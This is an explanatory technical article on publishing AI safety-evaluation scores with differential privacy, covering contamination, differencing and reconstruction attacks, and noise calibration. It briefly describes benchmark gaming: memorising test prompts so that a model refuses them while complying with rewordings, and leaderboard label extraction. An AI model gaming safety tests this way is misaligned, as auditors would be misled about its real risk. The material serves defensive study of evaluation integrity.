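# Publishing AI safety-evaluation statistics with differential privacy when scores are unbounded

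## What a published score can reveal, and what differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a dataset while limiting how much they can disclose about any single record. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard account, updating the 2006 conference paper that introduced the idea. The US Census Bureau has since used differential privacy for published statistics, and software companies have used it for browser usage data. AI developers face a similar problem with safety evaluations, which measure how often a model does something harmful or how capable it is at a dangerous task. They may want outsiders to see the average result without seeing the prompts, conversations or individual scores behind it.

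### What an evaluation produces, and why the records stay secret

A safety evaluation consists of items, each of which is one test prompt or task together with the score the model received on it. In a test of 1,000 harmful requests, for instance, a grader might give a 1 whenever the model complies and a 0 whenever it refuses. Other scores have no natural upper limit, such as the number of steps an agent takes to finish a task. The developer then computes aggregates, which are statistics over many items. If the model complied with 247 of the 1,000 requests, the mean score is 0.247 and the developer reports a violation rate of 24.7%.

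Other developers want safety-evaluation statistics so they can compare them with results for their own models and safeguards. Auditors and governments want to check them against thresholds set by a company or by law, and the public has an interest in knowing how risky a product is. Few of these readers need to see individual test items.

Developers have good reasons to withhold the items. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to culture a pathogen is hazardous because anyone who reads it can use it. Some items are real conversations that users did not write for publication. Other evaluations use passages of training text, for example to measure how much of it a model repeats verbatim, and that text may be private. Even a harmless item loses its value once it enters a later model's training data, because the model can then reproduce the answer without having the ability the item was meant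 to test.

The evidence for this loss of value, which the field calls contamination, is fairly direct. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped. The gain came purely from memorisation, since scores fell back to the uncontaminated level when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them. Prediction error on the test solutions revealed contamination at much lower levels. The team estimated the lowest error that training on clean data could achieve with unlimited computing power, and almost every model trained on even one copy of the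 test set had a lower error than that.

The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and further training on fresh text weakened the effect. So the figure of 100 copies should not be applied to other models, though the effect probably has the same direction in them.

The harm contamination does depends on how the score is used. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' results on original test items with their results on paraphrases. In models fine-tuned on leaked test items, they measured an average inflation of 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet across 47 public models, the rankings on original and paraphrased items had a correlation of 0.997. Contamination among those models was slight or shared about evenly, so it hardly changed their order. This is reassuring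 for leaderboards, but less so for safety evaluations, where a score often has to meet a fixed threshold. A model trained on the test prompts might refuse all of them and still comply with reworded versions.

### How exact aggregates leak

One pass/fail item among 1,000 moves the mean by at most a thousandth, which looks too little to matter. Subtraction recovers it all the same. Suppose a developer publishes a mean of 0.247 over 1,000 items, then withdraws one badly worded item and publishes the mean of the other 999, which is 0.246246… The calculation takes one line:

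1,000 × 0.247 − 999 × 0.246246… = 247 − 246 = 1

The model complied with the withdrawn request. Rounding both means to three decimals does not hide this, because 246 is the only whole number that gives 0.246 when divided by 999 and rounded. For scores that can take any value, the same rounding leaves an uncertainty of about 1 in the missing score, which hides little if the model took 5,000 steps on that item.

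This is a differencing attack. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe the medical version, in which an attacker counts the people in a database who have the sickle cell trait, then counts again leaving out anyone named X. The difference reveals X's status. They also explain that checking each new question against earlier ones is a poor defence, because a refusal to answer can itself be informative and, if the query language is rich enough, there may be no procedure for deciding whether two questions form an attack.

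In the worked example the developer supplies both figures by accident. An attacker who can choose what the evaluator measures can learn far more. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, entered a medical-imaging contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, without training a classifier. The organisers kept the labels of 512 test images secret but told each contestant the exact average log-loss of a submission. The log-loss of one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the contestant assigned to the correct label. In each round, Whitehill assigned equal probabilities to the three possible labels on most images, so their share of the average was predictable. For the few remaining images, six in most rounds, Whitehill chose probabilities so that each of the 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations of labels would give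 a different average. The reported average therefore revealed all six labels. After 98 rounds Whitehill had all 512 labels, a loss of 0.00000 and fourth place among 848 contestants.

The trick needs a score with a wide range. Log-loss has no upper limit in principle. Organisers commonly forbid probabilities below 10⁻¹⁵, but the score can still reach about 34.5, which is enough to keep 729 averages distinct. Adding a little noise does not necessarily prevent the trick. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) describes attacks that work for any number of labels and succeed even on noisy scores.

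A hidden test can also become less reliable even if no item is exposed, because developers use its scores on one model to choose the next. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) did this deliberately on snapshots of four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of systems that each sent prompts at random to one of two models, then used the feedback to combine the systems by majority vote. When the benchmark reported an overall score only if it set a new record, the combined system ranked first on the reused test but not on fresh items in an average of 49% of trials. When the benchmark reported task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had dominated, the figure was 95%. They leave open how often ordinary development causes this problem, but a breakdown by task clearly reveals more than a single overall score.

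### Rebuilding the records, and recognising one

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how much approximate counts can reveal about a database. Their database is a string of n secret bits, which could be the pass or fail marks of n evaluation items. An attacker asks how many 1s various subsets contain, and each answer is off by at most B.

Suppose first that the attacker gets an answer for every possible subset and searches for any string of bits that fits all the answers to within B. The true string fits, so the search will find a candidate. On the subset of items where the truth is 1 and the candidate has 0, the true count and the candidate's count differ by the number of items in the subset. Both counts are within B of the same published answer, so the subset has at most 2B items. The same reasoning applies to the items where the truth is 0 and the candidate has 1, so the candidate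 is wrong on at most 4B items overall. With 1,000 items and errors of up to 5, the attacker gets at least 980 right.

Asking about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets is infeasible, but a number of questions polynomial in n is enough for reconstruction when the errors are small compared with √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 items. Reconstruction also takes little computation. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) reports simulated attacks on noisy counts in which a laptop solved every reconstruction problem in under four seconds.

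*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) correctly objects that the theory does not make every database uniquely reconstructible. A developer who publishes one violation rate over 1,000 items reveals very little about most of them. But safety reports tend to break results down by type of harm, language, attack method and model version, and every cell of such a table adds a constraint on the same hidden scores. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022) shows that an attacker can rebuild complete rows of census data from published aggregates and rank them by how likely they are to be real. The attacks did much better than guesses based on the general population, so the information came from the aggregates themselves. *DeSIA* (2025) targets a single unknown attribute of a record instead of the whole database, and finds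 that even a limited number of fixed statistics can put that attribute at risk. The attacker there cannot choose which statistics are published, which is closer to the position of someone reading a safety report.

In a membership attack, the attacker already holds a record and tries to find out whether it was in the data. The best-known case comes from genetics. Studies of a disease used to publish how common each variant was among the patients, at hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome. Someone with a person's DNA can compare it with those frequencies and with the frequencies in the general population. The person's contribution at any one position is tiny, but the small effects add up over so many positions and can show that the person was among the patients and therefore has the disease. Dwork and Roth recount that the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded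 by ending public access to the aggregate frequencies from studies they fund.

Someone could try a similar attack on an evaluation. If they suspected that a certain prompt was in a secret test, they could run it on many models and check whether the models' published scores correlated with their results on that prompt. A few dozen published means would be much weaker evidence than a genome, but a developer who identified test prompts this way could train on them.

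### The definition

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a published figure. One cannot read it off the figure itself. Call the procedure M, and call two datasets D and D′ neighbouring if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come only from random choices inside M, usually noise that the publisher adds to the true value. A procedure without randomness cannot meet the definition unless its output does not depend on the data, so publishing an exact mean fails the definition however many items the mean covers. The amount of noise depends on the statistic's global sensitivity, which is the most the statistic can change when one record changes.

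"Differ in one record" has two common meanings. Here it means replacing one record with another while the number of records, n, stays fixed and public. Dwork and colleagues use it to mean adding or removing a record. Replacing a record amounts to one removal and one addition, so a guarantee of ε under their definition may guarantee only 2ε under replacement. Two published values of ε are comparable only if both publishers use the same definition.

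Take δ = 0 for now, the case called pure differential privacy. With ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.72, and it has a plain meaning in terms of bets. Suppose a gambler knows every item in a test except one, and gives even odds on whether the model complied with that one. After seeing the published figure, the gambler's odds can shift to at most 2.72 to 1 in either direction, or a probability of 73%. Someone who began at 1% can reach no more than 2.7%. The limit multiplies the odds, whatever they were at the start:

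| ε | Factor on the odds | Starting from 50%, at most | Starting from 1%, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% | 16.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

Differential privacy also limits how well an attacker can test for a fact about a record. At ε = 1, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will detect the fact, when it is true, at most 13.6% of the time.

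There is no agreed way to choose ε. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call a value of 1 or less conservative. They note that many deployments have used values up to 20, and that experiments at the upper end of that range have not always found meaningful protection. The institute has since replaced the draft with a final version by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025). At ε = 10, as the table shows, the bound allows an attacker to become nearly certain about a record, though an attacker may not get that far in practice.

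The δ term allows for rare events in which the e^ε bound fails. A procedure that picks one of 1,000 items at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with δ = 0.001, even with ε set to 0, because any given item has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure. But the procedure publishes a complete item every time it runs, so a sensible δ is far below 1/n. Near and Darais suggest 10⁻⁵ for most comparisons between guarantees, which is a hundredth of 1/n for a test of 1,000 items.

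Once a figure satisfies the definition, anyone can process it in any way, such as rounding it, turning it into a letter grade or a ranking, or combining it with any other documents, without weakening the guarantee. This property is called post-processing. It holds because any set of final results corresponds to the set of noisy figures that lead to them. The inequality holds for that set of figures, so it also holds for the results. The one condition is that the later computation does not use the original data again. A developer who draws the noise five times and publishes the figure nearest the true mean has used the data again, so the stated ε no longer applies.

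### What the promise leaves out

In the usual example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises a smoker's premiums. The smoker is worse off, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's record, so under differential privacy it has leaked nothing about the smoker. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that a standard that instead compared an observer's beliefs before and after publication would count every general discovery as a breach of privacy.

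The same goes for evaluations. If a developer publishes a noisy violation rate of 97% on requests for phishing emails, readers can infer that the model would comply with nearly any such request, including each one in the test. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this inference, because readers could still draw it if the developer replaced any single item. The gambler's odds above therefore apply to someone who already knows the other items, or for whom those items carry no information about the missing one. Someone who learns about the missing item by learning about the whole category can shift their odds further.

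The guarantee does not cover the topic of a test set, for the same reason. A title such as "uplift in pathogen synthesis" reveals what the developer is worried about, and replacing one item does not change the title. If the existence of a test is sensitive, no amount of noise added to its score will hide that the test exists.

Information can also leak in ways that differential privacy doesn't cover. Near and Darais warn that publishing a noisy statistic does not reduce the risks of publishing exact statistics from the same data, and that a breach of the raw data nullifies the guarantee. For an evaluation, information could leak through a sample prompt in an appendix or a contractor who helped write the items. It could also leak through the model, since anyone with access can type in a suspected prompt and see the response, however the developer protected the average.

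The strength of differential privacy's guarantee depends on what counts as one record, called the unit of protection. Near and Darais imagine a café that sells 632 lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the record is a single sale, differential privacy hides whether the customer bought one latte more or less, but an observer may still be able to tell a heavy buyer from an occasional one. If the record is everything a customer bought, the guarantee covers that difference too. A guarantee of ε for one record weakens to kε for a group of k records, so twenty paraphrases of one dangerous prompt, each protected at ε = 1, have a joint guarantee of only ε = 20.

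The unit of privacy in an evaluation could be the evaluation item, the user or the training example. If it is the item, neighbouring datasets differ in one prompt or task and its score. Where the items come from real conversations, the unit could be the user, and everything one person contributed would count as a single record. A training example is a document or sequence on which the developer trained or fine-tuned the model. Training examples belong to a different dataset from the test items, so readers cannot tell which dataset a stated ε covers unless the publisher names the unit.

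## Adding noise to scores with known limits

A test is simplest to publish when the evaluation item is the record to protect and every score lies between two limits, a and b, that the developer fixed before running the test. Pass/fail scores have a = 0 and b = 1, while a grader's ratings of how harmful each response is, on a scale from 0 to 10, have a = 0 and b = 10. The running example is a test of 1,000 prompts in which the model complied with 42, a violation rate of 4.2%. The developer wants to publish this rate with ε = 1.

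### How far one item can move the mean

Suppose item i has the score xᵢ, and someone replaces it with an item whose score is yᵢ. The other n − 1 scores stay the same, so they cancel when we subtract one mean from the other:

|mean(D) − mean(D′)| = |xᵢ − yᵢ| / n ≤ (b − a) / n

The two scores differ most when one is a and the other is b, so the global sensitivity of the mean, written Δ, is exactly (b − a)/n. The sensitivity is 1/1,000 for the violation rate and 1 for the number of violations.

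The limits in this formula must not come from the scores themselves. Suppose the scale runs to 10 but the highest rating in a test is 7. If a developer set b = 7 to add less noise, the amount of noise would depend on a single item, because a neighbouring dataset could contain a 10, and the noise is meant to hide that kind of dependence.

The formula also assumes that replacing an item changes only that item's score. This is true if the developer runs each prompt in a fresh conversation and grades each response separately. It may be false if the grader ranks responses against one another, or if an agent carries notes from one task to the next.

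An attacker can exploit such a dependence. *Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data* (Goldberg, Fanti and colleagues, 2025) simulates a face-recognition benchmark run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which contestants' software searches a private gallery of photographs. The attacker submits software that first looks for one particular person in the gallery, then does the rest of the test properly if it finds a match and badly if it doesn't. The published accuracy then reveals whether the person is in the gallery. The attack identified 98 of 100 people who were there, with no false alarms. Because a single photograph could move the accuracy across most of its range, noise scaled to 1/n would have been far too small. The attack works only if the software sees the whole dataset at once, which is a good reason to run test items separately.

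### Laplace noise

The Laplace mechanism publishes the true statistic plus a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution. The distribution's density at y is e^(−|y|/s)/(2s), which has a sharp peak at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. Dwork and colleagues proved that setting the scale s to Δ/ε gives pure differential privacy.

The proof is short. Let f(D) and f(D′) be the true values of the statistic for two neighbouring datasets, and let z be any figure the developer might publish. The density of z under D, divided by its density under D′, is

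e^((|z − f(D′)| − |z − f(D)|)/s) ≤ e^(|f(D) − f(D′)|/s) ≤ e^(Δ/s) = e^ε.

The first inequality holds because the distances from z to two points cannot differ by more than the distance between those points. The second follows from the definition of global sensitivity. Since the bound holds for every z, it also holds for the total probability of any set of outputs, so the mechanism satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0.

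In the example, the scale is 0.001/1 = 0.001. Suppose a gambler knows 999 of the 1,000 scores, 41 of which are violations. The true rate is then either 0.041 or 0.042. If the developer publishes 0.0431, the two candidates are 2.1 and 1.1 scales away, so the figure is e^(2.1 − 1.1) = 2.72 times as likely if the last prompt was a violation as if it was not. The gambler can't learn more than this at ε = 1, and would learn less from a published figure between 0.041 and 0.042.

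The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale, which here is 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points. The noise is smaller than three times the scale in 95% of releases, so the published rate will usually lie between 3.9% and 4.5%.

Even without the noise, the violation rate has a sampling error of √(0.042 × 0.958/1,000) = 0.0063, if we treat the prompts as a random sample of the requests the developer cares about. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the noise raises the total error to 0.0065, an increase of only about 2.5%.

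It costs more in small tests. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the sampling error only in proportion to 1/√n, so a smaller test suffers more from the noise:

| Prompts | Standard deviation of the noise, ε = 1 | Sampling error at a 4.2% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.0020 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0063 |
| 200 | 0.0071 | 0.014 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.045 |

For a category of 50 prompts, the two errors are equal and combine to 0.040, almost as large as the violation rate. In general, the errors are equal when the category has 2/(ε²p(1 − p)) prompts, where p is the violation rate. At ε = 0.1, this size rises from 50 prompts to about 5,000.

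Privacy noise can exceed sampling error even in a large test. Karwa and Vadhan (2017), in *Finite Sample Differentially Private Confidence Intervals*, warn against looking only at the sample size, because the noise depends on the range of possible scores while the sampling error depends on how much the actual scores vary. Suppose a grader rates harm from 0 to 100, but nearly all responses get low ratings and the standard deviation is 2. With 1,000 prompts and ε = 1, the sampling error of the mean is 0.063 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14. The noise has to account for ratings in the 90s even though no response received one. Because the required noise grows with the range, no finite amount is enough when scores have no upper limit.

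Rare failures are even harder to report accurately. Suppose the model gave out usable weapon instructions once in 1,000 prompts. Noise on the count has a standard deviation of 1.4 failures. If there were no failures, the noisy count would still be 1 or more in 18% of releases, and if there were two, it would be 0 or less in 7%. Better statistical methods cannot fix this, because a test with no failures and a test with one are neighbouring datasets, and any procedure that let readers reliably tell them apart would violate the guarantee. To get within half a failure of the truth 95% of the time, the developer would need ε of about 6, which allows the gambler's odds to shift by a factor of 403. If outsiders must know about a single failure, the developer has to disclose it separately, without the protection of differential privacy.

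### Gaussian noise

The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It cannot give pure differential privacy. Suppose the statistic is Δ for one dataset and 0 for its neighbour. The ratio of the first dataset's density to the second's at a published figure z is e^((2zΔ − Δ²)/(2σ²)), which grows without limit as z increases. For large enough z the ratio exceeds e^ε, so the δ term has to cover those cases.

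The classical formula for the noise, in the version that Dwork and Roth popularised, is

σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives σ = 5.30Δ, which is more noise than necessary. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) derives the minimum noise needed, using a condition that follows from the ratio above.

The ratio exceeds e^ε when z is greater than t = Δ/2 + εσ²/Δ. Those outputs form the worst possible set S in the definition of differential privacy, because adding any other output to S, or removing one of these, reduces the gap between Pr[M(D) ∈ S] and e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. So it is enough to check the definition for this one set. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The chance of a figure above t is Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) under the first dataset and Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) under the second.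 The mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when

Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ.

Balle and Wang also prove that neighbours whose statistics differ by less than Δ need no more noise than this. There is no simple formula for σ, but binary search finds it quickly, and they have published code that does so. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, σ = 4.22Δ, which cuts the noise variance by more than a third.

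The classical derivation adds more noise than necessary because it drops the second term. At σ = 4.22Δ, the first term is about 20 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is about 19 × 10⁻⁶. Their difference meets the target of 10⁻⁶, but the first term alone is about 20 times the target.

The classical formula has a more serious fault at large ε, where it adds too little noise. Its proof covers only ε up to 1. As ε grows, the formula reduces σ in proportion to 1/ε, but Balle and Wang show that, for any δ a developer would choose, σ must eventually be at least Δ/√(2ε), which falls more slowly. Putting the formula's σ into the exact condition shows that a developer who asks for δ = 10⁻⁶ gets 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ at ε = 10 and 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ at ε = 20, 160 times the stated value.

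This mistake is common. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, found a dozen papers that had used the classical formulas at values of ε where they fail. Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, list deployments with a large ε, including LinkedIn's labour-market statistics at 14.4 and the US Census Bureau's 2020 redistricting data at 19.61. An auditor who sees Gaussian noise with ε above 1 should therefore ask how the developer calculated σ.

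For the single violation rate in the example, Gaussian noise is a poor choice even with exact calibration. Its standard deviation is 0.0042, three times that of Laplace noise, and the guarantee is weaker because δ is no longer 0. Balle and Wang's σ is the best possible only among normal distributions. Liu and colleagues roughly halve the expected error by mixing several normal distributions with centres spaced Δ apart, though their method handles only one number at a time. They say Gaussian noise remains popular because it combines well over many releases, almost all of it falls within three standard deviations of zero, and it never produces a figure that would be possible under one dataset and impossible under its neighbour.

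### Several metrics from one test run

Developers rarely publish just one number. Suppose a grader checks each of the 1,000 responses against 100 policies and the developer publishes a violation rate for each policy. Replacing one prompt could change each of the 100 rates by 0.001.

The proof above still applies if the developer adds independent Laplace noise to each rate. The density ratios for the rates multiply, so their exponents add, and the noise has to be scaled to the sum of the changes, called the L1 sensitivity. Here that sum is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, so the noise on each rate has a standard deviation of 0.14.

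The amount of Gaussian noise needed depends on the L2 sensitivity, the square root of the summed squared changes, which is √(100 × 0.001²) = 0.01. If we treat the 100 rates as one point in a space with 100 dimensions, this is the largest straight-line distance the point can move when one prompt is replaced. Independent normal noise of equal size spreads out the same way in every direction, so we can rotate the axes until the whole move lies along one of them. The replacement then leaves the other 99 coordinates unchanged, which reduces the problem to the single-number case with Δ = 0.01. The exact calibration gives a standard deviation of 4.22 × 0.01 = 0.042.

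| Metrics that one item affects | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0014 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 0.0141 | 0.0133 |
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.042 |

(The entries are standard deviations for 1,000 prompts at a total ε of 1.)

Gaussian noise is better for nine or more metrics, or for 15 or more with the classical formula. But a noise level of 0.042 would still obscure a 4.2% violation rate, which is the same size. The developer would need 10,000 prompts to publish 100 such rates with noise of 0.0042 each.

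The developer can also add different amounts of noise to different metrics. Zhao and colleagues show that the joint guarantee for several Gaussian releases depends only on the sum of Δᵢ²/σᵢ², where Δᵢ is the sensitivity of metric i and σᵢ is its noise. A developer who cares most about the headline violation rate could assign half of that sum to it and split the rest evenly among the other 99 metrics. The headline rate would then have noise of 0.0060, slightly less than its sampling error, while the noise on each of the others would rise from 0.042 to 0.059.

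Some metrics don't need their own noise. If every response counts as either a refusal or compliance, the refusal rate is 1 minus the compliance rate, so the developer can add noise to one and calculate the other from it. This calculation is post-processing, so it uses no more of the privacy budget. Adding independent noise to both would use more of the budget, and the two published rates wouldn't add up to 100%.

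Counts for categories that do not overlap also need much less noise than the number of categories might suggest. Dwork and colleagues point out that replacing one record in a table of counts can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1, so the L1 sensitivity is 2 however many cells the table has. If the categories and their sizes are public, and a replacement prompt must come from the same category, the L1 sensitivity of the violation counts is 1.

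Suppose the 1,000 prompts fall into 20 such categories of 50. The developer can publish all 20 violation rates at a total ε of 1, each with the noise of 0.028 from the earlier table. Readers can add up the noisy counts to estimate the overall rate, but the noise in that estimate is 0.0063, compared with 0.0014 if the developer had published only the overall rate. If prompts can belong to several categories, the developer must limit the number of categories per prompt and scale the noise to that limit.

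### Metrics that are not means

Many safety tools are classifiers, such as a filter that flags harmful prompts. Their results are often ratios of counts, such as precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. All these ratios come from four counts: harmful and flagged, harmful and missed, harmless and flagged, and harmless and passed. The developer can add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each count and calculate every ratio from the noisy counts.

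This doesn't work so well for metrics that cover every possible flagging threshold. The best known is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Another is average precision, which is the mean of the precisions measured with the threshold set at each harmful prompt's score in turn. Boyd, Lantz and Page (2015) developed private versions of both in *Differential privacy for classifier evaluation*. They point out that reporting a classifier's exact performance can leak information about the test data, even if the classifier was trained with differential privacy. The derivations and experiments below follow Boyd's doctoral thesis, *Mitigating the Risks of Thresholdless Metrics* (2014), which includes the same line of work.

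Suppose there are n₁ harmful prompts and n₀ harmless ones. The AUC is the share of the n₁ × n₀ pairs in which the harmful prompt has the higher score. Each harmful prompt appears in n₀ pairs, so changing its score can move the AUC by at most n₀/(n₁n₀) = 1/n₁. Likewise, changing a harmless prompt's score can move it by at most 1/n₀. Boyd shows that replacing a harmful prompt with a harmless one, or the reverse, changes the AUC by at most 1/min(n₁, n₀), as long as there are at least two of each.

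With 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, the local sensitivity of the AUC is 0.002. The global sensitivity is 1, because it covers every possible test set, including one with a single harmful prompt, where one replacement could move the AUC from 0 to 1. Noise scaled to the global sensitivity would make the result useless, but noise scaled to 0.002 would break the privacy guarantee, because the amount of noise would itself reveal something about how many prompts were harmful.

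Smooth sensitivity solves this problem. One multiplies the sensitivity at each possible number i of harmful prompts by e^(−β|i − n₁|), which shrinks as i gets further from the true number n₁, and uses the largest result. Replacing one prompt changes the smooth sensitivity by a factor of at most e^β, so the noise level reveals little about any one prompt. β depends on ε and δ, and is about 0.034 for Laplace noise with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

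The smooth sensitivity is still 0.002 with 500 prompts of each kind, but with 42 harmful prompts and 958 harmless ones it is 0.24, ten times the 1/42 that applies to the actual data. The method therefore works badly for tests with few harmful prompts, unless the developer adds more.

If the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts are public and a prompt can be replaced only by one of the same kind, the AUC has a fixed sensitivity of 1 over the smaller number, and ordinary Laplace noise is enough. Goldberg and colleagues make a similar assumption for fraud detectors. Boyd rejects it because the label is often the most sensitive part of a record, and someone who knew all the other labels could deduce the last one from the totals. That is a strong objection when the label is a patient's diagnosis, but it matters less in a safety test whose developer states that it wrote 500 prompts to be harmful.

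Average precision is more sensitive than AUC, because one harmless prompt at the top of the ranking can halve the precision at the first threshold. Boyd's bound on this sensitivity is roughly 2 ln(n₁)/n₁ when n₁, the number of harmful prompts, is large. With 500 harmful prompts, the bound is 0.025, about twelve times the figure for AUC.

The experiments support this. Boyd trained ordinary classifiers to predict income on one dataset and diabetes from health records on another, then compared private results with exact ones on test sets of various sizes. With 1,000 examples of each class, the private AUC was reasonably accurate for ε above 0.25. Errors in average precision were much larger and shrank more slowly as ε increased. On small test sets, most private values fell outside the possible range, so the procedure moved them to 0 or 1.

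A developer might want to publish the whole ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful prompts flagged against the share of harmless prompts flagged as the threshold varies. An exact curve can expose a record to someone who knows the rest of the test set. *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning* (2014) describes a private alternative. Boyd notes that adding separate noise at every threshold works poorly, because the privacy budget must be divided among more points as the test set grows.

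For some statistics, a larger test does not reduce global sensitivity. The highest harm rating in a test can go from a to b when one item changes, so its global sensitivity is b − a whether there are 50 prompts or 50,000. The median has the same worst case, since half the ratings could be at a and half at b, and changing one item could then move the median from a to b. A developer who wants to convey how bad the worst responses were can instead publish the share of responses rated 8 or higher, which has a sensitivity of 1/n.

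## Whether noise on a score protects the training examples

Laplace noise with a scale of 0.001 hides one prompt in a test of 1,000. It doesn't hide the documents used to train the model, because prompts and training examples affect the score in different ways.

Replacing one prompt changes only one of the 1,000 scores, but replacing one training example means retraining the model, which may change its response to every prompt. In the worst case, one model complies with all 1,000 prompts and the other refuses them all. Unless the developer can prove a tighter limit, the global sensitivity of the mean of scores between 0 and 1 to one training example is therefore 1, a thousand times its sensitivity to one prompt.

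### How far one training example can move a score

Suppose the developer wants ε = 1 for training examples and adds noise only to the score. The Laplace mechanism then needs a scale of 1/ε = 1. With a true violation rate of 4.2%, 67% of the published figures would fall below 0% or above 100%. Readers couldn't reliably tell a fairly safe model from a dangerous one, because no published figure would be more than 2.4 times as likely under a rate of 4.2% as under a rate of 90%. A bigger test would not help, because when the sensitivity is fixed, the amount of noise does not depend on the size of the dataset (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, 2025).

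Noise sized to protect test items barely protects training examples. A noise scale of 0.001 with a sensitivity of 1 gives ε = 1,000, which allows an attacker's odds to shift by a factor of up to e^1000. With 10,000 prompts and the same ε = 1 per prompt, ε for training examples rises to 10,000.

One document among billions will usually have far less influence than this. But differential privacy needs a limit that holds for every pair of neighbouring training sets, and nobody can establish one by experiment, since that would mean retraining the model for every possible replacement. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, explains that for simple models such as logistic regression, it is possible to prove a limit on how far a single example can move the fitted weights. The proofs generally assume that the loss function is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global one, and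 that training reaches that minimum. Deep neural networks rarely satisfy either condition. Ordinary training is already partly random, for instance in how it selects batches, but research on whether this randomness gives any privacy was still at an early stage in 2023.

In a small training set, a single example can greatly change a model's score. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one mathematics problem at a time, rewarding it for correct answers. Before training, the model scored 36.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training on one geometry problem raised its score to 74.4%, while training on a problem that was too hard for it raised the score only to 45.0%. These two training sets are neighbours because each contains one example, but the resulting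 scores differ by 147 test problems. Item noise at ε = 1 would have a scale of one test problem, so it could not hide which example the team had used.

Changing only the answer key also had a large effect. With one algebra problem, accuracy reached 74.8% when the answer in the key was 12.8, and 57.0% when it was 4.

Training on a single example is the extreme case, and for some problems most of the gain may have come from teaching the model to correctly format its answers. But developers fine-tune models on a few hundred examples, and they can't assume that each example has a negligible effect.

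### Adding the noise during training

The usual remedy is to add noise while the model is learning. For each training example, a computer calculates a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect its error on that example. Ordinary training averages the gradients over a batch of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, limits what any one example can contribute:

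1. Choose a random batch. Each example has the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is greater than a limit C, shrink it to length C and keep its direction. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add normal noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the total, and divide by the batch size.
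5. Adjust the weights using the result, then start again with a new batch.

After gradient clipping, adding or removing one example changes the summed gradient by at most C, whatever the example contains, so the Gaussian mechanism applies. Clipping the evaluation scores would not limit an example's influence on the model. Every training step uses part of the privacy budget, and software called a privacy accountant calculates the total used over the whole run. Random batches reduce this total because an example cannot affect a step if it isn't in the batch.

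The final weights depend on the training data only through the noisy gradients. Any safety score the developer later computes from the weights is therefore post-processing, as long as the test does not use the training examples. The developer could publish a thousand such scores without added noise and not weaken the guarantee for those examples. The guarantee also holds against someone who downloads the model.

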